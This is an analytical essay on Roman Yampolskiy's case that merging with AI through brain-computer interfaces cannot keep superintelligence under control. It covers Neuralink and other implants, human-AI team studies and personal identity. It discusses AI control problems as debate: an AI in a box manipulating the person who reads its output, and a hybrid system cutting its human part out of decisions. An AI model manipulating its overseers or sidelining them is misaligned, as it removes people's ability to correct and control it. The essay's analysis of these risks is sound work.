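# Roman Yampolskiy on merging with AI and brain–computer interfaces

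## Yampolskiy, the control problem and what merging means

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, does not think people can stay safe from a superintelligent AI by joining their brains to it. He argues that the human part of such a hybrid would soon have nothing to add and would slow the system down, so the system would eventually remove it.

Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. Merging means joining a human brain and an AI so closely that they work as one system. This would require a brain–computer interface (BCI), a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Merging has supporters in Silicon Valley, including Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, partly in the hope that a faster link to computers would help people keep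 up with AI. Yampolskiy's objection to merging comes from his broader case against building superintelligence at all.

### His case against superintelligence

Yampolskiy founded the University of Louisville's Cybersecurity Lab and teaches AI there, from undergraduate to doctoral level. Nate Hagens, who interviewed him on 1 September 2026 for the podcast The Great Simplification, introduced him as the originator of the AI safety field. That is generous, since Eliezer Yudkowsky and others were writing about the same dangers in the early 2000s, but Yampolskiy was still early and was publishing on how an AI might escape confinement by 2012. He began by hoping to solve the control problem, and says it took him almost a decade to conclude that nobody could. His 2024 book is titled *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*.

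He compares controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", by analogy with the perpetual motion machine. The controls would have to work forever without a single failure, however much the AI improved itself and whoever tried to hack or misuse it, and he does not believe complex software can do that. He therefore advises never building a superintelligence. "A pause is not enough," he told Hagens; he wants a permanent ban, with the United States and China pressing their leading laboratories to stop at the same time. He favours narrow AI instead, which is built for one kind of task. His example is a model that only folds proteins, which a person uses to cure diseases.

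The analogy is looser than it sounds, because a perpetual motion machine would violate the conservation of energy and no comparable law forbids safe software. His case therefore depends on his more specific arguments about the limits of prediction, explanation and verification, and on the premise that one failure is enough for catastrophe. Fridman challenged that premise in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, saying that language models misbehave all the time and that it is a big leap from there to the deaths of billions. Yampolskiy replied that the more a system can do, the more damage its failures cause. The victim of an ordinary hack gets a new password and a new credit card, but extinction allows no second attempt. Someone could accept that every bug he predicts will occur and still reject his conclusion, if they expect a very capable AI's early failures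 to be survivable and to teach its makers something.

Yampolskiy often puts the chance of catastrophe above 99%. He told Hagens not to read much into the exact number, which is just his way of saying he believes control is impossible.

### The control problem, and why merging looks like an answer

The control problem is how to ensure that an AI more capable than people keeps doing what people want. Engineers handle a modest version of this problem in ordinary software by testing. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that schedules flights. Its makers can list the ways it might go wrong, such as a departure later than the date the traveller has to arrive, and check each one. Nobody can write that list for a system that does new physics, because nobody knows beforehand what it will come up with. Yampolskiy also thinks that looking inside the system does not help enough. A neural network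 is a very large matrix of numbers, and a researcher who learns what one cell responds to still cannot say how the whole network reaches a decision.

Another option is containment, or boxing, in which researchers run the AI in an isolated environment with no internet access and study its inputs and outputs. Yampolskiy has worked on boxing and thinks it gives researchers more time. But a box is only useful if somebody looks at the output, and the AI could manipulate that person.

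He also points out that nobody has ever produced a reliably safe human. Employees steal data and spouses cheat, despite morals, ethics and lie detectors. Societies cope with this because people have roughly equal power and intelligence, so a group can restrain any one member, but a superintelligence would end that equality.

Testing and boxing both assume that the controller and the AI are separate and that the AI will eventually be stronger. If people merged with the AI, there would be no separate AI to control, and they would become more capable whenever it did. The rough equality that Yampolskiy describes would return, at least among those who had merged. But this depends on the human part staying in control, and being part of the system does not guarantee that.

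### Three things people call merging

The word covers at least three arrangements, and Yampolskiy's argument is aimed at only one of them, the implant that forms a hybrid.

In the loosest sense, people merge with AI when they use it all day through a phone or a screen. The brain and the AI remain two systems that communicate through fingers, voice, eyes and ears. That slow channel is the interface bottleneck, which Musk wants to widen. Yampolskiy does not count such tool use as a gain in human intelligence. When Fridman asked whether a fair measure of people should include the tools they make, Yampolskiy answered that he pictures a human with paper and a pencil. Otherwise one could add a superintelligence to the human side at any time, which to him "seems like cheating".

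A hybrid would need much more: an implant that exchanges signals with an AI so quickly and in such detail that brain and machine think as one system. In *The Merge*, a profile of Neuralink's first patient, Vance describes this as a Silicon Valley idea called the Merge, the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. This is the version Yampolskiy attacks, in which a living brain remains part of the system. He calls a brain that holds back the rest of the system a "biological bottleneck".

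Uploading would mean running a copy of a person's mind on a computer, without the living brain. Nobody can yet make such a copy of a human mind. The bottleneck argument as it stands does not apply to uploading, because no biological part would remain to slow the system. The usual worry about uploading is whether the person survives the copying or only the copy does.

### How an implanted BCI works

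Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in a 2016 accident, received Neuralink's first human implant on 28 January 2024. According to Vance, a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot then sewed very fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. Electrodes on the threads lie right against the neurons and pick up their electrical signals. A device about the size of a quarter sits in the skull at the other end of the threads and sends the data wirelessly to a computer.

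Software then has to decode the signals. The user attempts or imagines a movement, and a program that has learned which signal patterns go with which movements identifies the intended one. It then turns that movement into a command, such as moving the cursor left or entering a letter. Typing can work the same way. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a system in which participants tried to move their paralysed hands or fingers, and an AI model predicted which keys on a QWERTY keyboard those movements would most likely have hit.

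Antipov (2026) explains in *Рекорд мозга* that the signals of individual neurons shift and grow noisy, so the decoder starts to make mistakes and needs retuning. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings from its trial participants to find patterns that stay stable over time. Some decoders then lasted weeks instead of days, and certain users needed only about ten minutes of calibration a week, down from ten minutes a day.

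### What implants can do in late 2026

Neuralink had 21 recipients in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). By late November the company reported "30+ participants", according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. It gave that figure when the US Food and Drug Administration permitted LINK, which Neuralink calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. LINK is open to some people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that attacks the nerve cells behind voluntary movement. The permission covers only the trial, and the implant remains experimental.

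Recipients use it to control computers, phones and, in some cases, robotic limbs. One of them, Nick, has fed himself with a robot arm. The best rate published for a person is 11.32 bits per second, which Neuralink announced in the autumn of 2026. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so this rate is like picking the right target out of roughly 2,500 every second. It measures how quickly and accurately the user selects targets, not how fast the pointer moves. Laboratories set different tasks and calculate the rate differently, so rankings between them are unreliable.

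Paradromics' *Clinical Study* page lists a much larger figure for a rival implant, the Connexus: more than 200 bits per second. That figure comes from a benchmark of how much information the device collects, so it is not comparable to the score of a person steering a cursor.

For people who have lost their speech, whether they can hold a conversation may be a better measure than bits. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) covers a study in *Nature Medicine* of one patient who used an implant every day for two years, without researchers on hand, and worked full time. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that its first participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had talked to her grandchildren on the phone in words she chose herself. The better of the two typists in the *Scientific American* report typed 22 words a minute, with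 1.6% of the words wrong.

All of these devices read from the brain, whereas Neuralink's next product, Blindsight, would write to it. A processor converts camera images into electrical pulses, which the implant delivers to the visual cortex so that a blind person sees spots of light called phosphenes. Nobody had received the implant when Musk said on 3 December 2026 that the first human implantation was close (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*).

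None of this is close to a hybrid mind. The implants that read brain signals detect an intention to move or speak and produce the output that a hand or mouth would have produced. Tesla North says an able-bodied person with a mouse usually reaches 8 to 10 bits per second, so Neuralink's record means that someone who cannot move can now use a computer about as fast as everyone else. The gain for the user is enormous, but the interface bottleneck remains roughly as narrow as it is for anyone at a desk.

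Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". His implant relies on a decoder, a narrow AI program that infers where he wants the cursor to go. To ask a chatbot something, he moves the cursor to its window and reads the reply on the screen, like any other user. Memories and judgements cross the link only as movements he has decided to make.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from 2024, Musk predicted that the link would reach 100 or 1,000 bits per second in the coming years and perhaps a megabit per second after five years, which is nearly 90,000 times the 2026 record. Even at that speed, it would be unclear what to send, because nobody has shown how to turn an AI's reasoning into signals that a brain could take up as its own thought, and Blindsight aims only to produce spots of light.

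### Where Yampolskiy has spoken about merging

Merging did not come up in the September 2026 conversation with Hagens. Yampolskiy discussed it on four earlier programmes:

- 2024: Lex Fridman Podcast, episode 431
- July 2025: *The Joe Rogan Experience*
- 2025: *The Diary of a CEO*, Steven Bartlett's interview podcast
- May 2026: *Closer To Truth*, Robert Lawrence Kuhn's series on science and philosophy

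## The argument that the human part becomes a bottleneck

Yampolskiy's fullest statement of the argument takes up about forty seconds of his 2024 appearance on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman had asked whether people could reach safety by merging with AI as it improves. Written out as premises, Yampolskiy's answer goes like this:

1. A hybrid lasts only if the human and the AI both contribute something to it.
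2. People are still more capable than AI in many ways, so a link to AI today would make a person "superhuman in many ways".
3. Once the AI is smarter and more creative than the person, the person contributes almost nothing.
4. A part that adds nothing and slows down the rest is a "biological bottleneck".
5. The system removes that part, "either explicitly or implicitly".

Yampolskiy expects merging to work well for a while and then stop working as the AI improves.

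He did not explain the last phrase, but he spoke of losing "any participation in the system". This could happen in two ways. The system might cut the person out, for instance by disconnecting the implant. Or the person might stay connected and approve every decision while the AI makes all of them.

Yampolskiy had written about the second possibility years earlier in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. The paper describes missile defence systems whose operators have a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, and robots that locate snipers and point them out to soldiers. Soldiers who have come to trust such a robot are more or less carrying out its orders, and giving the robot its own gun would only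 remove the formality of a human pulling the trigger. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly warns against keeping a human "ceremonially" in the loop.

### Why a slow part costs more as the rest speeds up

A hypothetical example shows why there is pressure to remove the person. Suppose a job has 100 one-minute steps and a person does 10 of them, so the job takes 100 minutes. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, its 90 steps take 0.9 minutes, but the person's 10 steps still take 10 minutes. The job then takes 10.9 minutes, 92% of it human time. If the machine did the person's steps too, the job would take one minute.

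Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction *h* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest runs *s* times faster, the whole job runs 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster. With *h* at 0.1, even an infinitely fast machine could not make the job more than 10 times faster. A faster interface, which Musk proposes, would save only the time the person spends passing messages. The person would still need the rest of the minute to think.

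Reducing the person's role to a final check does not remove the bottleneck. If the machine does all 100 steps in one minute and a person then takes a minute to approve the result, the check doubles the total time. If the machine were ten times faster, the check would take up 91% of the total.

The example depends on the steps happening one after another. A machine that can work on other jobs while the person thinks will finish each job later but may produce just as much overall. The example also counts only time, and a minute of human attention is worthwhile if it catches a serious mistake. Whether the person is a bottleneck therefore depends on whether they do anything useful in that minute.

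### Fridman's appendix

Fridman objected that having no use is different from being a bottleneck, and that people might end up like the appendix, which has little use but is still around. Yampolskiy replied that the human part would waste energy by being there. Fridman said that people are pretty energy efficient and could stick around, and Yampolskiy answered with a joke about becoming "an appendix to the history book of humanity".

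The energy reply is weak. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large AI data centre draws more than 100 million. Feeding eight billion people takes much more energy than their brains use, as well as much of the world's farmland. These demands are not negligible, but they are a separate objection from slowness.

Yampolskiy could have given a better answer. A useless part is harmless only if nothing has to wait for it. If the AI does not wait for the person, the person is not a bottleneck but no longer takes part in decisions, which is implicit removal. Fridman is right that the human part could survive this way, but it would not be in charge. That defeats the purpose for anyone who wanted to merge in order to keep control. Someone who mainly wants people to stay alive could be fairly content with it, and the bottleneck argument does not show that the AI would go further and kill them.

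Fridman also suggested that human consciousness might be useful to the system and very hard to reproduce in silicon. Yampolskiy said he assumed Fridman was conscious but had no idea how to test for it or what effect it had, and that a simulation could behave exactly the same way. A system that chose its parts by what they do would then have no reason to keep a conscious one. But a moment later he allowed that consciousness might simplify how a mind controls itself, which would make it useful.

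A few minutes earlier, Yampolskiy had called consciousness "the only thing which matters". That is consistent with this objection, because consciousness can matter enormously to people even if a machine could do the same work without it. But a system whose goals included preserving what people care about would keep the conscious part anyway, so the objection depends on the system's goals as well as on what the human part can do.

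### Contributing goals or a veto

The first premise has the same gap, because Yampolskiy counts only ability as a contribution. Someone who commissions a bridge may do none of the engineering and still decide where it goes. Similarly, the person in a hybrid could supply the goals or veto the AI's plans without being as intelligent as the AI.

Merging might even help give an AI the right goals. Yampolskiy told Fridman that nobody has shown how to turn an instruction like "make it good" into something a programmer can write down. The human in a hybrid would not need to do this, because they could react to each plan as it came up. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a similar idea for uploads, in which an AI works out a person's goals from the uploaded brain and the person gives feedback.

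They also warn that AGIs might become better at changing human values than people are at changing the AGIs' values. An implant that writes to the brain would give an AGI a direct way to do this, and the person might then keep supplying goals that the AGI had put there.

A veto takes less ability than doing the work, but the person still has to notice when a plan is wrong, and people are not very good at this once they trust a machine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%, and experience reduced the drop but did not prevent it. In another experiment, recruiters given a better AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. If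 that carries over to hybrids, a veto would become less effective as the AI improved.

Groups also sometimes keep members who do not contribute. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of retired people. The young could band together and take their wealth, but do not. AGIs that respected the law might let humanity retire in the same way.

Their counterexample, taken from the economic historian Gregory Clark, is the British working horse. There were 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. A weaker worker can still be worth employing, since the stronger one cannot be everywhere at once. Every horse could have kept its job at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed.

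Unlike horses, pensioners have votes and property, and most of them were once in charge. A person in a human–AI hybrid would be safe only if they had similar protections and the AI, or whoever controlled it, respected those protections.

### What studies of human–AI teams have found

Of Yampolskiy's premises, researchers can partly test only the third, that people will end up contributing almost nothing. They can compare people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. To show that the person adds something, the team must do better than the AI alone, not just better than the person alone.

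Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments of this kind, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Human–AI teams scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

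The average hides a split that matters more here. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both results with the same experimental design:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

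Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, so people who were bad at the task could overrule the AI when it was right.

This is close to the pattern Yampolskiy describes, in which the person helps at first and later hinders. But most of the AI systems were not generative, and about 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. When they made something, such as a text or an image, teams did slightly better (0.19), although with only 34 results this could be chance.

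Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. They report 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 54 of the experiments also tested the AI alone, and in those the team fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces that shortfall to 0.20.

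These numbers are only a rough guide, because results varied widely between experiments and the researchers' own checks covered only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, since picking the higher of two measured scores sometimes rewards luck.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That finding is exploratory, but it suggests that some of the loss comes from how people and AI work together rather than from people having nothing to contribute.

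A medical study supports the same point more directly. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had 101 US physicians write treatment plans for cases that general doctors typically send to specialists. Each physician did two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked, for a total of 606 plans. The researchers scored the plans against lists of actions that specialists had rated as good or harmful.

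Access to AI helped physicians, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Adding all of those suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or GPT-5.4's responses to them received separately, which means the physicians knew things the AI had not told them.

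This is good evidence against "contributes nothing", at least for 2026. But the combined score is hypothetical, and the comparison is with GPT-5.4 in a short chat, not with the best AI available. A useful second opinion also doesn't have to come from a human. When Wu and colleagues had AI models check each other's plans, a model improved a plan from another company's model by an average of 2.6 percentage points more than it improved its own. The benefit came from combining reviewers that make different mistakes.

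None of these teams was a hybrid in Yampolskiy's sense, because everyone read the AI's advice on a screen. A faster link to the AI, which a supporter of merging might propose as a fix, could help a physician who did not have time to read every suggestion. It would not stop people from overruling correct answers, because they have already received the answers they overrule.

### Could a better brain keep up?

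Yampolskiy does not think improving the human brain would solve the problem. He said on *The Diary of a CEO* that enhanced brains could not keep up with silicon. The simplest reason to believe him is that a processor runs through billions of cycles a second, while a neuron fires at most a few hundred times. That comparison overstates the chip's advantage, because a brain does an enormous amount of work in parallel. The better argument is that AI can improve faster than brains can. Engineers can replace an AI model within months and copy the new one everywhere, while changing a brain means changing living tissue that has to keep working throughout.

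Sotala and Yampolskiy illustrate the argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky's analogy that it is easier to build a Boeing 747 than to upgrade a live bird until it can carry passengers. They also report earlier versions of the bottleneck argument from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. De Garis argued that the electronic part of a hybrid would be so much more powerful than the biological part that the hybrid would barely differ from a pure AGI. Kurzweil supported connecting brains to computers but thought it would keep people level with AGIs for only a couple of extra decades.

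In a 2015 survey, Yampolskiy and his co-author were less sure. They replied that the outcome depends on how the brain is extended. An extension that shared the brain's basic architecture and gradually grew into it might leave the person roughly human, with the same values. They listed merging with machines among the most promising options for the medium term. But they also remarked that partly biological brains would be "bottlenecked by the speed of the biological component". They used this as a reason to prefer uploading, and by 2024 Yampolskiy was using it as a reason to expect that merging would not last.

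Yampolskiy told Fridman that he had no objection to the idea that AI might end up only five times smarter than people instead of a million times. He also said that extra intelligence does not show on easy problems such as tic-tac-toe, where an IQ of 500 would give no visible advantage. He added that an AI needs only some advantage to dominate in the long run. But an AI could dominate people and still have a use for them, and if the gap in intelligence stayed small, people might go on being useful for a long time.

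### Who does the removing

Explicit removal requires a system free to drop its human part. If the AI did what the person wanted, the person could tell it to keep them connected and wait for their decisions, even slow ones. The hybrid would be less efficient than a pure AI, but it would stay a hybrid. So when Yampolskiy says the system removes the person, he is assuming the person cannot control it, which is his general thesis.

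Yampolskiy more or less grants this later in the interview, when Fridman asks whether AI might help humanity spread into space. He says that depends on whether "we are somehow controlling it", and if we are, "everything's possible".

The argument therefore does not establish explicit removal on its own, because someone who thinks people can control a superintelligence has no reason to accept the fifth premise. It still has some force against people who propose merging as the way to get control, since they cannot start by assuming that they have it.

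Implicit removal, by contrast, can happen even if every AI is perfectly obedient. Two rival companies might use hybrids like the one in the example. One waits for its people and takes 10.9 minutes over a job, while the other has told its AI to go ahead without them and takes one minute. The first company will lose business until its own managers give their AI the same instruction.

Sotala and Yampolskiy expect the human part to become a bottleneck wherever the stakes are high, opponents are adapting and decisions have to be fast. In an arms race, they write, people may have little choice but to hand over more and more control. Their examples include warfare and financial trading, where trading algorithms already make decisions in fractions of a second.

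Sotala and Yampolskiy also consider how the same competitive pressure could change the mind itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom speculated that people might hand over many of their skills to external modules that are not conscious, and that those who did could outcompete those who refused. He also thought that humour, love and parenting might fade among uploads because they would no longer help anyone succeed. The economist Robin Hanson argued that employers would copy the uploads who worked best, so the population would come to consist of minds that did not object to being copied or deleted. Most of these scenarios involve uploads, which are much easier to copy and edit than living brains, so the changes would happen more slowly in a hybrid. Sotala and Yampolskiy do not treat every such change as bad, and note that values have always shifted between generations.

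This second route depends on people significantly slowing the work and on rivals being unable to agree to wait for them. Neither is certain. If governments could enforce the ban on superintelligence that Yampolskiy wants, they could probably also enforce a rule that hybrids wait for their human members.

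## What happens to the person, and which implants Yampolskiy would accept

Yampolskiy doubts that a person who merged with AI would still exist, even if the hybrid never removed its human part. He told Joe Rogan this in July 2025 and raised a third objection, that an implant would give outsiders access to the brain. He also described an implant he would probably use himself.

### "Extinction with extra steps"

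Rogan argued that technology changes so much faster than biology that "the only way to really survive is to integrate". According to the machine-made transcript in Speak AI's *#2345*, Yampolskiy asked what a person could give a superintelligence. Rogan said people had nothing to give it, but could become part of it before it had no use for them. Yampolskiy replied that they would disappear in it. When Rogan agreed that they would no longer exist, Yampolskiy asked whether that was "like extinction with extra steps", and Rogan said it was.

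Rogan's agreement does not count for much, because a few minutes earlier he had described integration as something he feared. He then imagined an Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, being told that one day it would fly through the sky staring at a phone and take medication to sleep, and refusing. But no individual Australopithecus turned into a modern human, whereas merging would happen within one life, and much of its appeal is that the person who has the operation will still be there to enjoy the results.

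### Would the merged person still be you?

Philosophers call this the problem of personal identity. It is separate from the question of whether a merged mind would be conscious. Chalmers (2014) shows this in *Mind Uploading* with an imaginary twin who matches you molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same conscious states as you, but anyone who killed you and spared the twin would still have killed you. A merged system might likewise be conscious and remember your childhood without being you.

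Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagine a shop selling a bundle of enhancements called Merge, which gradually moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Whether the customer survives depends on what a person is. The four theories they discuss also give different answers for a milder case, an implant added to a brain that stays intact:

| Theory | What survival requires | Implant added to an intact brain | Brain replaced piece by piece |
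|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-based materialism | The same living brain | Person survives | Person dies at some point |
| Psychological continuity | Memories, beliefs and character that carry on | Person survives unless these change radically | Person may survive |
| Soul theory | The same soul | Depends on whether the soul stays | Depends on whether the soul stays |
| No-self view | Nothing, as there is no lasting self | Question does not arise | Question does not arise |

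The best argument that a person could survive a merger is that it could happen slowly. Chalmers describes a tiny device that attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it and replaces it, then moves on to the next until no neurons are left. If every replacement behaves exactly like the original, the person goes on acting as before and need not notice anything. Chalmers finds it implausible that consciousness would vanish all at once when one particular neuron was replaced. He also finds it implausible that consciousness would fade gradually, because the person would at some stage have lost much of their experience, such as colour, while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. He concludes that consciousness would most likely remain throughout.

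This argument covers only exact replacements, whereas people want to merge with AI to think better than before. It also doesn't settle whether the result would be the same person. Even if no single replacement seems enough to end someone's life, all of them together could, just as removing grains of sand one at a time eventually destroys a heap even though no single grain seems to make the difference.

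*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) considers a bigger step, an operation that replaces half of your brain with silicon circuits. The philosopher Derek Parfit rejected the intuition that the patient who wakes up must either be you or not be you. He thought a person survives as a nation does, through continuities that can be stronger or weaker, and there may be no definite answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066.

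If Parfit is right, someone who merged might partly survive, and "extinction" would be too simple a description. But Parfit also concluded that survival as such does not matter, and that people should care less about a future self as its links to them weaken. Weir thinks this leaves transhumanists with a dilemma. They need something like Parfit's view to argue that a person could become a machine, but their reason for wanting to become one assumes that survival matters in the ordinary way.

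### Schneider's doubts, and what the claim needs

Susan Schneider, the philosopher who co-wrote the paper about Merge, calls herself a transhumanist but doubts that people would survive the more radical enhancements. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), she illustrates the problem with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a man with a brain tumour pays a company to transfer his mind into an android. After the scan, he finds himself still in the scanning tube and still ill. The android has his memories too, and they cannot both be him, so having a person's memories and character is not enough to be that person.

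The copying problem counts against uploading more than against a slow merger, which involves one brain with a continuous history. Schneider has a different worry about a slow merger, which she calls "brain drain". She told the science journalist John Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that if the mind depends on a working brain, replacing too much of the brain with microchips would at some point kill the person.

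They might not get any warning. *How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, an optimistic essay on LessWrong, proposes upgrading an implant in small steps so that the new consciousness still feels like the old person, and killing the biological brain once most of the consciousness comes from the implant. But feeling like the same person is poor evidence of being the same person. Turner and Schneider point out that a duplicate with all your memories would probably also believe it was you, so no test of its behaviour could settle whether it was. They recommend "metaphysical humility" and advise people to supplement working brain tissue without replacing it. They also want regulators to require sellers to tell customers about the identity debate, just as drug companies have to disclose medical risks.

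Yampolskiy's claim is stronger than Schneider's, since he says the person disappears and she says nobody knows. For him to be right, at least one of these would have to happen:

- The person is their brain, and merging eventually gets rid of it.
- The person is their memories and character, and the AI changes these so drastically that continuity breaks.
- Machine parts cannot be conscious, and they take over the work of the parts of the brain that are.

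Connecting a living brain to an AI does not guarantee any of the three. A hybrid still contains the brain, so on the first theory in the table the person survives for as long as the brain does. On the second, the person would not cease to exist just because the AI was much larger than the human part. An adult's mind contains far more than a five-year-old's, but people don't usually think the child has died. Yampolskiy could answer that a child grows into an adult partly through its own choices and experiences, while most of a merged mind would come from elsewhere. That worry is reasonable, but whether it applies depends on how the merger happens.

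His second objection is therefore much stronger if the bottleneck argument is right and the system drops the brain. Chalmers also sees pressure to drop it, writing that people who want to match machines in speed and capacity will "probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely". But someone can accept this without concluding that the person would be lost. Chalmers himself leans towards thinking that a person could survive even an upload that destroyed the brain, though he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it.

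### Hackers, pain and private thought

The third objection does not depend on any theory of identity. Yampolskiy told Rogan that direct access to the brain would be "a backdoor to our consciousness, to our pain and suffering centers". When Rogan asked why an AI would want to make people suffer, Yampolskiy said the short-term danger was a human hacker. In the long term, he said, an AI might hurt people as a side effect of doing something else, or retrain or control them. He also called the technology "the ultimate violation of privacy", because it would immediately reveal whether someone disliked the dictator.

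Rogan added that people would start tailoring their thoughts to stay safe. Yampolskiy said there was no experimental evidence on how such access would change a person. There was still none in October 2026, when *Promises but Also Perils*, a commentary on surveillance through neurotechnology, repeated a call for research into whether regular users learn to regulate their thoughts.

Causing pain or retraining someone would require an implant that sends signals into the brain. Doctors already use a crude kind, the deep brain stimulator, to treat Parkinson's disease. An attacker who took control of one might switch it off or change its pulses, which could do serious harm but is a long way from rewriting someone's beliefs.

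Reading private thoughts is closer to being possible. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study published in *Cell*, reports recordings from the motor cortex of four people with severe speech loss, three from ALS and one from a stroke. Three of them imagined saying sentences the researchers had given them while a computer decoded the signals in real time. The computer got 14% to 33% of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26% to 54% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two participants tried.

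Those participants were cooperating, so Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech they had not asked for. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoder picked up numbers that tended to rise as they counted. But when participants thought about open-ended subjects, such as a favourite food or film quote, the output was mostly gibberish. Such an implant cannot yet report what its user thinks of the dictator, though it can sometimes detect silent counting.

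Inner speech turned out to look like a weaker version of attempted speech, and a decoder that had learned only from attempted speech could pick up some imagined sentences too. Kunz and colleagues therefore tested two safeguards:

- They trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This worked on recorded data, but they had not yet tried it live.
- They locked the decoder until the user thought of a password, "Chitty Chitty Bang Bang", as The New York Times (2025) reported. In a live test with one participant, the system correctly judged whether she had thought it 98.75% of the time.

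Both protect well against accidental leaks, but they would do little against the people Yampolskiy has in mind. The brain signals still reach the computer, so a hacker or government that controlled the decoder could remove the lock.

The risk also depends on where the electrodes are. Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, distinguish devices that decode an intention to communicate from those that decode language without such an intention. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, a commentary on their paper, explains that signals for moving the mouth and tongue mostly accompany a deliberate attempt to speak, while the networks that handle meaning are active whether or not a person wants to say anything. Reading from those networks would threaten privacy much more.

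Sankaran and Chiong also give a historical reason to take Yampolskiy's dictator seriously. In the 1970s, the US National Institute of Mental Health and the Department of Justice funded research on using psychosurgery and electrical brain stimulation to control urban unrest.

For someone who cannot speak, the risk may still be worth taking. The participants in the *Cell* study who had tried both methods preferred inner speech, because attempting to talk was tiring.

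### The implant he would probably use

Rogan asked what Yampolskiy would do once Neuralink was everywhere. Yampolskiy said he was "100% behind" narrow tools. He would probably use a narrow implant that gave him more memory and perfect recollection. Ideally, it would not need surgery and would sit on the head like headphones.

By that standard he should also welcome implants that let paralysed people move a cursor or speak, since each does one job. According to an automated summary of his *Closer To Truth* interview, he calls cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear, a harmless enhancement, and a full merger parasitic. This fits the standard, but an automated summary is weak evidence of what he said.

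The memory aid is easy to reconcile with his second objection because it would add to an intact brain, and on the psychological theory it might help a person survive. Turner and Schneider give the example of an Alzheimer's patient who uses an external device to keep her memories. They worry that a chip with very good recall could tempt people to live in the past, but that is a much smaller problem than extinction.

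It is harder to reconcile with his third. Making the AI narrow limits what it can do but does not keep hackers out. A device that stored memories and returned them directly to the brain would have to both read and write, which is the access he warned Rogan about. A headset would at least be easy to take off. Something like SenseCam, a small camera worn around the neck that takes pictures throughout the day, would need no access to the brain, but a hacker could still steal the pictures, and it would not be an implant.

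Rogan objected that even a narrow implant was a slippery slope. Yampolskiy agreed, but said people had very little choice: "become irrelevant or participate". This is hard to reconcile with the bottleneck argument that even people who participate become irrelevant once AI is better at everything.

The remark makes more sense if he meant irrelevant compared with other people. The Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reposted an article about a TED talk in which D. Scott Phoenix predicted that a colleague would get a brain chip first, and that others would hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, and then give in. A memory aid could help someone keep up with colleagues who had chips. If governments adopted the permanent ban on superintelligence that Yampolskiy wants, the slope would also stop short of the merger he fears, because there would be no superintelligence to merge with.

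Yampolskiy's next example supported Rogan's point. He described someone, apparently Musk although the transcript garbles the name, who had funded AI safety research and spoken out about the danger, but then decided that superintelligence was coming anyway and "might as well be his". Rogan thought that was unfair to Musk, but Yampolskiy had just used the same reasoning to justify getting an implant.

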